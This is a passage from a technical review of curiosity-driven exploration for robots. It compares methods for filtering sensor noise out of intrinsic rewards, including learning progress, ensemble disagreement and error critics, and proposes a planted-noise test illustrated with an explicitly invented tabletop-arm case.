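
They tested both versions on a simulated two-joint arm with a one-pixel camera. The front wall of the simulated room had a checkerboard whose squares became finer from left to right, the ceiling showed white noise, and the other surfaces were plain white. Over 20,000 movements, R-IAC avoided the ceiling and the white surfaces, and moved from the coarse squares to the fine ones. IAC also avoided the noise but showed no clear preference for the checkerboard. IAC's forward model was still better than one trained on random movements, and R-IAC's was the best of the three.

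The second test resembled the problem a robot faces in discovering its own hand. A simulated robot had a camera at the tip of one arm and could see its other hand, clouds drifting at random behind a window, or a blank wall. R-IAC had the hand near the centre of its view about three times as often as the other methods. IAC was only slightly better than random movement. Baranes and Oudeyer averaged the results over 30 runs of 100,000 movements. At the AIBO's speed of one action per second, each run would take about 28 hours.

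Avoiding noise was therefore not enough to make IAC efficient, because a robot can ignore the clouds and still waste time on a blank wall. Baranes and Oudeyer left tests of learning efficiency on complex real robots to future work. They also note that neither method plans ahead, so neither would deliberately cross an area with little to learn to reach one with more.

### Why slow learning looks like noise

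Learning progress is zero for noise only on average, and a robot calculates it from a few readings. For normally distributed noise with variance σ², the difference between two averages of n squared errors has a standard deviation of

2σ² / √n

With σ² = 0.04 and n = 20, this is 0.08/4.47 ≈ 0.018. A real improvement of 0.05 is 2.8 times as large and stands out, but an improvement of 0.01 is about half as large and is hard to tell from noise.

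Suppose the robot compares the flickering patch with a noise-free object whose prediction error is falling. If the object's progress is 0.05, the patch appears to make more progress in about 0.3% of comparisons. If the object's progress is 0.01, this rises to about 29%. The problem gets worse with more patches. With ten, the largest progress value that arises by chance averages 0.028, so a robot that always chooses the region with the most progress will usually choose a patch over the object whose progress is 0.01.

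R-IAC's random choice of region doesn't remove the problem. R-IAC subtracts the lowest progress of any region from every region's progress before converting the results into probabilities. If a drawer has a progress of 0.05, one screen has 0 and a second screen has −0.02 by chance, the adjusted values are 0.07, 0.02 and 0. The robot then goes to the first screen 22% of the time, although its predictions there haven't improved.

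Collecting more readings helps, but how many the robot needs depends on how much there is to learn. If the error drops once by 0.01 and then stays level, the robot needs 500 readings in each average for that drop to stand out as clearly as the 0.05 drop. If the error keeps falling by 0.01 every 20 readings, 59 readings in each average are enough, because longer averages also capture a larger fall.

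Even short averages require many interactions on a physical robot. Comparing two averages of 20 errors takes 40 visits to a region, so the 700 interactions of Pathak and colleagues' Sawyer arm would cover only 17 regions. Oudeyer and colleagues typically average 25 errors and compare the result with the average from 15 visits earlier. The two averages share ten errors, which reduces the chance variation in their difference to about 0.012. But the difference also captures only 15 visits of improvement, so slow learning is about as hard to detect as with two averages of 20.

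Changes in the noise can also be mistaken for learning. If a lamp's flicker weakens and its variance drops from 0.04 to 0.03, the robot records progress of 0.01. The same problem arises when the robot moves between a dark corner and a brightly lit table in the same region. When a collision bends the gripper, the error rises, the progress turns negative, and the robot avoids the movements it needs to relearn.

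### A second network instead of regions

Splitting regions on one sensor reading at a time works for the AIBO's short list of readings but not for camera images, where no single pixel separates a drawer from a screen. According to Zarifis and colleagues, *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (2020) instead compares the forward model with a slowly updated copy of itself. In 2025, Hou and colleagues replaced that copy with a prediction of its error, a method they call Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM).

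LPM updates its forward model at regular intervals. A second network, the error model, learns from recent errors how large the previous version's error would be for a given observation and action. After each step, the bonus is

r = (predicted log error of the previous model) − (log error of the current model)

The logarithm makes the bonus depend on relative improvement. A fall in error from 0.25 to 0.20 gives a bonus of ln 1.25 ≈ 0.22, and so does a fall from 0.025 to 0.020. For noise, both terms have the same average, so the bonus averages zero. Because the error model generalises between similar images, the robot does not have to store regions or revisit the same place 40 times.

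Each bonus is still noisy, and how noisy depends on the number of readings it is computed from. For a single normally distributed reading, the log of the squared error has a standard deviation of 2.2, and detecting an average improvement of 5% as clearly as in the earlier example would take over 15,000 readings. For an image of 784 pixels with independent noise, the standard deviation is 0.05, so eight images are enough. LPM should therefore work better with camera grain than with a few noisy joint readings or with flicker that changes all pixels together.

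Hou and colleagues also claim that the bonus rises with information gain. Their proof shows that the bonus is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and that under certain conditions one is zero exactly when the other is. The bonus could still be large when the gain is small. The proof also assumes normally distributed noise of equal strength everywhere, which is the harmless case. The researchers say the theory is hard to extend beyond this assumption.

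### Results in noisy mazes and games

On the handwritten digits from the earlier tests, LPM gave similar bonuses for predictable and random digits from the start, and both bonuses reached zero after about 150 training steps. An aleatoric mapping agent, which subtracts a predicted variance, took about 400 steps to reach zero and gave the two kinds of digit different bonuses during that time.

The next test was a simulated maze of three rooms with 2,176 positions, where the agents received only their curiosity bonus. One version had a wall of random pixels in the middle room. In another, a random photograph replaced the view when the agent stood idle. LPM visited the most positions in both, with averages of 1,434 and 1,340 over ten runs. Without noise, a method that rewards views unlike those already seen in the episode visited the most positions, with 1,276.

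On MountainCar, the simulated car task from the first section, the agents could trigger random readings. The table gives the share of the state space they visited, as the mean and spread of five runs:

| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5 ± 9.1% | 67.0 ± 14.6% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 ± 2.0% | 61.0 ± 5.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5 ± 14.5% | 28.0 ± 10.1% |
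| Aleatoric mapping agent | 33.0 ± 12.3% | 13.2 ± 4.6% |

Hou and colleagues emphasise that LPM lost the least coverage, but disagreement was clearly better without noise. LPM led in the noisy version, but if the spreads are standard deviations, its lead over disagreement is smaller than the standard error of the difference, about 7 points. LPM's noisy runs also varied more than those of any other method, as one might expect with only two readings per observation.

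LPM had the highest score in four of six comparisons, which covered three Atari games, each with and without noise. Adding an idle action that showed a random photograph reduced LPM's score by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in UpNDown, and left it almost unchanged in Ms. Pac-Man. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very rare rewards, LPM began to score within 20 million steps.

None of these experiments used a robot, real or simulated. A robot taking ten steps a second would need 23 days of continuous movement to complete 20 million steps. The noise was also much cruder than a robot's, since a photograph that replaces the whole view is easier to recognise as noise than a gripper that slips now and then.

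### Rewarding the improvement still to come

Unlike LPM, which rewards what the model has just learned, Curiosity-Critic (Bhaskara and Wang) aims to reward what the model can still learn. It starts from how much each training step improves the model's predictions on everything the agent has seen so far. Calculating this directly would require testing the model on all of that data after every step.

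The sum can be simplified if later improvements count as much as early ones. Suppose the error for one situation is 0.25 when the agent visits it, and training later reduces it to 0.15, 0.08 and finally 0.01. The improvements are 0.10, 0.07 and 0.07, which add up to 0.24, the first error minus the last. The agent can therefore receive the whole amount at the visit:

r = (current error) − (error that will remain after training)

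Nobody knows the second term in advance, so a network called the critic estimates it. After each update of the forward model, the critic learns to predict the remaining error. This resembles variance subtraction, but the critic can predict any measure of error.

Bhaskara and Wang tested it in the simulated grid whose noisy half trapped an agent that sought prediction error. These are the average errors on the learnable half after 35,000 steps:

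| Bonus | Error |
|---|---|
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
| Random network distillation, given the agent's position | 2.22 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Improvement after one training step | 2.94 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| Random network distillation, given the pixels | 6.84 |

The one-step bonus, which is close to Schmidhuber's 1991 proposal, avoided the worst of the trap but did worse than no bonus. Curiosity-Critic spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half. When it used the true noise floor instead of the critic's estimate, it spent 95% of those steps there and the error was 1.74.

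The critic came within 5% of the true noise floor after 400 steps. The grid made this easy because every noisy cell had the same noise level, so the critic could generalise from one to the next. A version that stored a separate estimate for each cell took almost twice as long to bring the forward model's error below 3. On a robot, the noise floor varies with light, speed and contact, so the critic would have more to learn.

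Slow learning is also a problem here. The critic trains on the error left after the latest update, which is much higher than the final error when something is only half-learned. If an object's error is 0.25 and falls slowly, the critic soon predicts almost 0.25 and the bonus nearly disappears. Bhaskara and Wang point out that an estimate that is too low corrects itself, because the agent keeps returning to the noise and the critic gets more data. An estimate that is too high keeps the agent away, so the critic may never get the data to correct it. They have tested the method only in this grid, not on a robot.

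### Predictive curiosity on simulated arms

*Learning to See through Action* (2026) brings a learned error baseline to robot arms, but only in simulation. Zarifis and colleagues used a UR10e and a Franka with a fixed colour camera. Their system, DySCOVER, adds two rewards. One is the error a network makes when it compresses the camera image and rebuilds it. The other compares the forward model's error e with an expected error b, which a second network predicts from older data:

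r = max(0, ln e − ln b)

DySCOVER compares almost the same two quantities as LPM, expected and actual error, but with the sign reversed. If the expected error is 0.05 and the actual error is 0.04, LPM rewards the improvement and DySCOVER gives no reward. If the actual error is 0.06, DySCOVER gives a reward of 0.18 and LPM's bonus is negative. DySCOVER therefore rewards unusually large surprises rather than learning progress. Constant noise receives less reward than it would from raw prediction error, but the average stays slightly positive because DySCOVER sets negative values to zero.

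After 10 million steps, DySCOVER's network reconstructed unseen images with 14.5% less error than one trained on data collected with the image reward alone. Adding raw prediction error instead of the adjusted version lowered reconstruction error by 6.8%. In a scene with objects, DySCOVER moved them more than 5 cm about 18% more often than the image reward alone.

Zarifis and colleagues describe no added noise source, so their experiments do not test resistance to a noisy TV. The image reward would probably be vulnerable to one, because a network that compresses images cannot rebuild random pixels accurately. Static on a screen would keep that reward high even if it did not affect the second term.

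## Choosing filters for a robot and testing that they work

Each filter described so far leaves noise from at least one source in the bonus. An engineer therefore has to combine filters, starting with those that target the largest entries in the robot's noise log, and then test the combination on the robot.

### Which filter works on which source

In the table, "removes" means that the source adds nothing to the bonus once the filter works, "reduces" means that it adds less, and "keeps" means that it adds about as much as before. "Unknown" means that neither theory nor experiments show which of these applies.

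| Filter | Sensor noise | Flicker and other background change | Imprecise motors | Complex contacts | The robot's body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair at source | reduces: more light means less grain | reduces: steady lamps stop flicker but people still move | reduces: joint history explains backlash | reduces: rubber grippers slip less | keeps: the arm is still in view |
| Mask over the robot | keeps: the rest of the image has grain too | keeps: the mask covers only the robot | reduces: it hides the arm's errors but not their effect on objects | keeps: the objects stay visible | removes: if the outline is accurate |
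| Inverse-dynamics features | reduces: grain doesn't help identify the action, but traces remain | removes: if the policy ignores the background | keeps: the robot's actions cause it | unknown: the features may omit the object | keeps: the arm reveals the action |
| Ensemble disagreement | reduces: the models converge on the average | reduces: slowly if every picture is new | reduces: the models converge on the average | unknown: the models may not converge where a tiny change decides the result | keeps: a short run covers too few poses |
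| Separated uncertainty | reduces: if the predicted variance is right | reduces: if the predicted variance is right | reduces: the variance can depend on the action | unknown: the model may treat learnable contact as noise | keeps: the error on the arm is mostly ignorance |
| Learning progress | reduces: noise cancels over many readings | reduces: if its strength is steady | reduces: if its strength is steady | unknown: slow learning looks like noise | keeps: until predictions of the arm stop improving |

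AC-State's features ignored a television behind a real robot arm, which supports the "removes" given for background change. For noise that the robot triggers itself, the best comparison is Hou and colleagues' test on a simulated car, where learning progress lost the least coverage and inverse-dynamics features lost the most.

The contacts column is the least certain, and recent work has not settled it. *Tactile Curiosity Drives Robot Interaction* (Iten, Proshkin and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that rewarded a simulated gripper for disagreement about its touch readings, its camera features or its compressed internal state. When the bonus left out touch readings, the gripper rarely engaged with the object. But the researchers did not test noisy, drifting or worn touch sensors, and they say their experiments don't establish whether a robot could separate such effects from real uncertainty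 about contact.

### Which filters combine, and in what order

Repairs come first because they reduce the noise that every later filter has to handle. For example, halving the noise variance halves the number of samples an ensemble needs to reach a given level of agreement.

The next choice is whether to compute the bonus from images with the robot masked out or from inverse-dynamics features. These two filters are hard to combine. If a mask removes the arm before the inverse model receives the images, the images before and after a movement through empty air are identical, so the model can't infer the action from them. If one attempt in six touches an object, the other five provide almost no training signal for the encoder. Giving the inverse model the joint readings doesn't help, because it can then predict the action without using the images.

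A robot in a quiet room is better off with a mask over its own arm and a pretrained image network, as in ALAN. If the camera is fixed, the engineer can also mask windows and screens by hand. Inverse-dynamics features are more useful when the background changes in places that nobody can mark in advance. These features still include the arm, so the forward model should receive the joint readings to help it learn the arm's appearance faster.

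The last step is to choose the bonus, which is computed from whatever the earlier filters leave. Disagreement works well with a predicted variance, because dividing the disagreement by the variance gives an estimate of information gain. Learning progress doesn't need a predicted variance, because steady noise already cancels out.

A robot that plans several steps ahead can also collect the same disagreement repeatedly within one plan. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, reduce the bonus for a step by the part of its disagreement that earlier steps in the plan already cover:

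r = ln(disagreement + noise level − part already covered)

If two steps in a row each have a disagreement of 1 in the same direction and the noise level is 0.1, the first step gets a bonus of ln(1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.10. The first step already covers 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91 of the second step's disagreement, so the second step gets ln(1 − 0.91 + 0.1) ≈ −1.66, not far above the −2.30 for a step with no disagreement. The bonus uses the same noise level everywhere, so it does not correct for noise that is stronger in some places than others.

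### What each filter costs

| Filter | Data from the robot | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Repair at source | 20 to 50 repeats of each command for the noise log | almost none |
| Mask | 200 labelled images in ALAN, or a 3D model and a calibrated camera | one extra network pass or rendering per image |
| Inverse-dynamics features | about 14,000 steps for nine arm positions in the AC-State test | an encoder and an inverse model that train alongside the forward model |
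| Disagreement | repeated samples of each noisy situation | several forward models, or several small networks on top of one |
| Separated uncertainty | about 200 readings to estimate a variance to within 10% | one more output per model |
| Learning progress | 40 visits to each region for two averages of 20 errors | a second network, or a list of errors per region |

Estimates of the computation needed to measure disagreement vary because the designs differ. Hou and colleagues say an ensemble needs much more computation than learning progress or a predicted variance, because it uses several models. Joseph and colleagues used five small networks that shared one large world model, and found that the bonus needed negligible computation compared with the world model. A typical run took about 20 hours on one graphics card. Their correction for repeated disagreement added less than 1% to the arithmetic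 but about 10% to the running time. On a physical robot, collecting data usually takes more resources than computing.

### The planted-source test

An engineer cannot switch off all the noise in a room, but can add a source that does have a switch. One simple choice is a tablet that lies on the table and shows static. The test compares three conditions:

1. **Off.** The tablet shows one frozen frame of static.
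2. **On regardless of the robot.** The tablet shows a new frame at every step.
3. **On only when the robot acts on it.** The frame changes when the gripper presses the tablet and is otherwise frozen.

The frozen frame keeps the tablet's appearance the same, so the conditions differ only in the noise. Inverse-dynamics features should pass the second condition and may well fail the third.

A fixed camera complicates the second condition. If the tablet is always in view, its static adds the same amount to the bonus whatever the robot does, so it can obscure other rewards but cannot attract the robot. To test for attraction, the engineer needs a camera that the robot can turn, or a bonus that uses only the part of the image around where the robot acts.

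The planted source should also resemble the noise the engineer is worried about. A tablet can reasonably stand in for screens and moving people. To imitate imprecise motors, software can add random offsets to the commands when the robot is working in one part of the table.

Testing a filter at a single noise level can miss the point at which it stops working, but each extra level takes more robot time. *Distracted Robot* (2025) tested how clutter affects a manipulation policy on a real UR5e arm with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 distracting objects. A filter test could similarly double the strength of the static at each step.

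### Changing only the bonus

When the bonus changes, the training algorithm, number of attempts, objects and starting poses must stay the same. In the Sawyer experiment, the training algorithm changed along with the bonus.

Joseph and colleagues followed this rule in simulation. They compared seven bonuses with the same world model and training procedure, and ran each five times per task without task reward. The robot's own actions triggered all the noise. In one task, a simulated UR5e pressed nine buttons, and every press of the centre button gave the arm and gripper new random colours.

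The results varied a lot between tasks, so a pass in one simulated environment is weak evidence about a different robot. In three noisy grid worlds, only the two bonuses based purely on disagreement still led to a useful number of successes. On the button task, however, the agent rewarded for prediction error in inverse-dynamics features lost only a moderate amount of coverage. Plan2Explore, which uses disagreement, lost coverage when a simulated four-legged robot could recolour the walls of its maze, although Joseph and colleagues describe disagreement as immune to such noise by construction.

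The test also needs two controls. The first is random actions, which show how often the robot would reach the noise source by chance. Zarifis and colleagues included them in their comparison on simulated arms, along with each of their two rewards alone and both together. The second is a bonus that should draw the robot to noise, such as plain prediction error. If a robot with this bonus also ignores the tablet, the source is too weak or too hard to reach, and passing the test is little evidence that another bonus filters out noise.

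Total predicted uncertainty could also serve as the vulnerable control. In *Predictability-Based Curiosity-Guided Action Symbol Discovery* (2025), a robot samples candidate actions and carries out the one whose predicted effect has the highest entropy. For a normal distribution with variance v, the entropy is ½ ln(2πe · v), which rises with v whether the variance comes from noise or from ignorance.

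### What to record

The most direct measure is the share of time the robot spends at the noise source. The engineer should subtract the share measured with the source off, because the robot may visit the tablet for other reasons, such as pushing it around. Attempts within one training run depend on each other, so each complete run counts as one observation.

The rate of contact with objects shows what the robot gives up. Iten and colleagues used the share of steps spent grasping. They also measured how evenly the gripper divided its grasps among four objects:

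effective number of objects = 2^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is object i's share of the grasps. Equal shares among four objects give 4, while shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give about 2.6. With a bonus for touch alone, the gripper concentrated on about one object. Adding disagreement about the camera features raised the number to about two.

Contact is also weak evidence of learning. In the button task without noise, Joseph and colleagues found that one bonus led to about ten times as many button changes as another, although both discovered a similar number of button patterns. After training, the engineer can test learning by measuring the forward model's error on a fixed set of pushes that the robot did not choose.

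The third record is the average bonus in each region of the table over time. Many systems rescale the bonus during training to keep its spread constant. A bonus that has almost vanished can then look as large as it did at the start, so the engineer should log the value before rescaling.

### Signs of capture

Three patterns in these records suggest that noise has captured the robot:

- **The bonus levels off above zero in one place.** This matters when the bonus in other regions keeps falling. Slow learning can look the same for a while, but a level that matches the measured noise of the source points to capture.
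- **The robot repeats camera or arm motions without contact.** It may wave its hand over the tablet or turn its camera back to it. The cause could also be the robot's own body, in which case the motions will continue when the tablet is off.
- **Interest drops when the engineer switches the source off.** This is the strongest sign, because nothing else has changed. The policy needs some training to respond, and a suddenly frozen screen may be briefly interesting in itself, so the recording should continue for perhaps 100 attempts.

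### A simulated model of the test

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple noisy-TV test in a simulated maze of four rooms. The agent starts at the top left and has to reach a goal at the bottom right. Its observation includes an extra number, z, which is zero in three of the rooms. In the bottom-left room, z takes a new random value between 0 and 11 at every step, whatever the agent does.

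One of the two methods compared, SGCRL, trains an agent to reach one fixed goal without any external reward. The agent moves towards places whose learned features resemble those of the goal, and this resemblance fades for places it has visited without finding the goal. The other method combines a reward for reaching the goal with random network distillation (RND), and trains the policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

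The design is a good model because the noise has a fixed location that the agent can enter or avoid, and the researchers also ran the maze without it. They looked beyond task success too, which hardly separated the methods. Noise reduced it by about 8% for SGCRL and 11% for RND. Coverage, the share of grid cells visited in 300,000 steps, differed much more:

| Method | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
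|---|---|---|
| SGCRL | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| PPO with RND | 0.82 | 0.91 |

Bastankhah and colleagues interpret the lower coverage with noise as robustness, but the two columns report coverage of different sets of cells. The maze has 121 cells without noise and 371 with it, because each position in the noisy room then counts once for each level of z. The increase of 250 is consistent with a noisy room of 25 positions and 11 levels of z, which would give 275 noisy cells and 96 quiet ones.

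RND visited about 338 cells, so at least 242 were noisy. SGCRL visited about 134, which could be all 96 quiet cells and 38 noisy ones, or mostly noisy cells. The second possibility is unlikely because SGCRL still usually reached the goal, but a curious robot without a task has no goal that we could use to tell the two cases apart. An agent that got stuck at a single spot in the noisy room would cover 11 cells there and a few on the way. Its coverage would be below 0.1, so it would seem the most robust by this measure. Counting positions and ignoring z would avoid the problem.

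Time in the noisy room is a better measure, and RND spent roughly two to four times as much of each episode there as SGCRL, even after RND had found the goal. However, the researchers don't report this figure for the maze without noise. Suppose RND spends 25% of its time in each room, while SGCRL spends 8% in the bottom-left room because it takes the other route to the goal. RND would then spend about three times as long in that room even without the noise.

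The two agents also differ in their training algorithm and reward, so even a corrected measure could not show that the bonus caused the gap. To show that, the researchers would have to train one algorithm with several bonuses and compare how long each agent spends in the room with the noise on and off.

In a second experiment, the agent could control z throughout the maze. SGCRL visited about 40% of the 1,331 cells and RND about 65%. Bastankhah and colleagues again count lower coverage as better, because the goal does not require changing z. A robot without a task could learn to control z, so exploring it would not be a sign of capture.

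### A tabletop arm from noise log to verdict (illustration)

This case and all its numbers are invented. An arm pushes small blocks on a table that the engineer has divided into nine regions. In each attempt, the policy picks a region and a push. A fixed camera records the result, and the bonus uses a 64-by-64-pixel crop around the push. The room has 50 Hz mains power.

The engineer works out how much each source adds to the summed squared error over the crop's 4,096 pixels:

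| Source | Measurement | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Camera grain | standard deviation 0.01 per pixel | 0.4 |
| Lamp flicker | standard deviation 0.03 per pixel | 3.7 |
| The arm | squared error 0.01 on 30% of the crop, after some training | 12.3 |
| Repeated identical pushes | extra variance over 30 repeats | 1.8 |
| For comparison: a block moves unexpectedly | difference of 0.4 on 72 pixels | 11.5 |

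The arm adds more than a moving block does, so it needs a mask. A mask made from a 3D model of the arm misses about 10% of the arm's pixels and reduces its contribution to 1.2. An exposure of 20 ms removes the flicker. The variation between pushes remains, and because the robot causes it, the engineer chooses disagreement rather than inverse-dynamics features.

For the test, a tablet in one region shows static that has a standard deviation of 0.1 and fills half the crop. The static adds about 20 to the squared error, nearly twice as much as a moving block adds. The engineer compares a disagreement bonus with a prediction-error bonus and with random actions, using the same algorithm to train with each bonus. Each method gets three runs in each of the three conditions, for a total of 27 runs. At 600 attempts per run and eight seconds per attempt, the runs take 36 hours.

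The engineer sets the pass mark in advance. Compared with the off condition, the share of attempts at the tablet may rise by at most 10 percentage points, and the share that touch a block may fall by at most 10. These are the averages over the last 200 attempts, with the share at the tablet first and the share touching a block second:

| Bonus | Off | Always on | On when pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
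| Random actions | 11%, 15% | 12%, 14% | 11%, 16% |
| Prediction error | 9%, 48% | 62%, 17% | 55%, 20% |
| Disagreement | 10%, 51% | 24%, 43% | 21%, 44% |
| Disagreement relative to predicted noise (added later) | 10%, 50% | 14%, 48% | 15%, 47% |

With prediction error as the bonus, the tablet traps the robot. The bonus at the tablet levels off at about 21, close to the 20 from the static, while the bonus for pushing blocks falls from 12 to 3. When the engineer freezes the tablet for another 100 attempts, the robot's share of attempts there drops from 62% to 18%.

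Disagreement does much better but still fails, because the share at the tablet rises by 14 and 11 points. Its bonus at the tablet is still falling after 600 attempts, so the robot would probably lose interest eventually, but the engineer doesn't have time for longer runs. She trains the models to predict a variance as well, and uses ½ ln(1 + disagreement/variance) as the bonus. Nine more runs take 12 hours. The share at the tablet now rises by only 4 and 5 points, and contact falls by 2 and 3 points.

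This combination is good enough for a table with a screen on it. The test with the tablet did not include pushes that go wrong, so before adding objects that roll or slip, the engineer repeats it with random offsets added to the push commands for one region.
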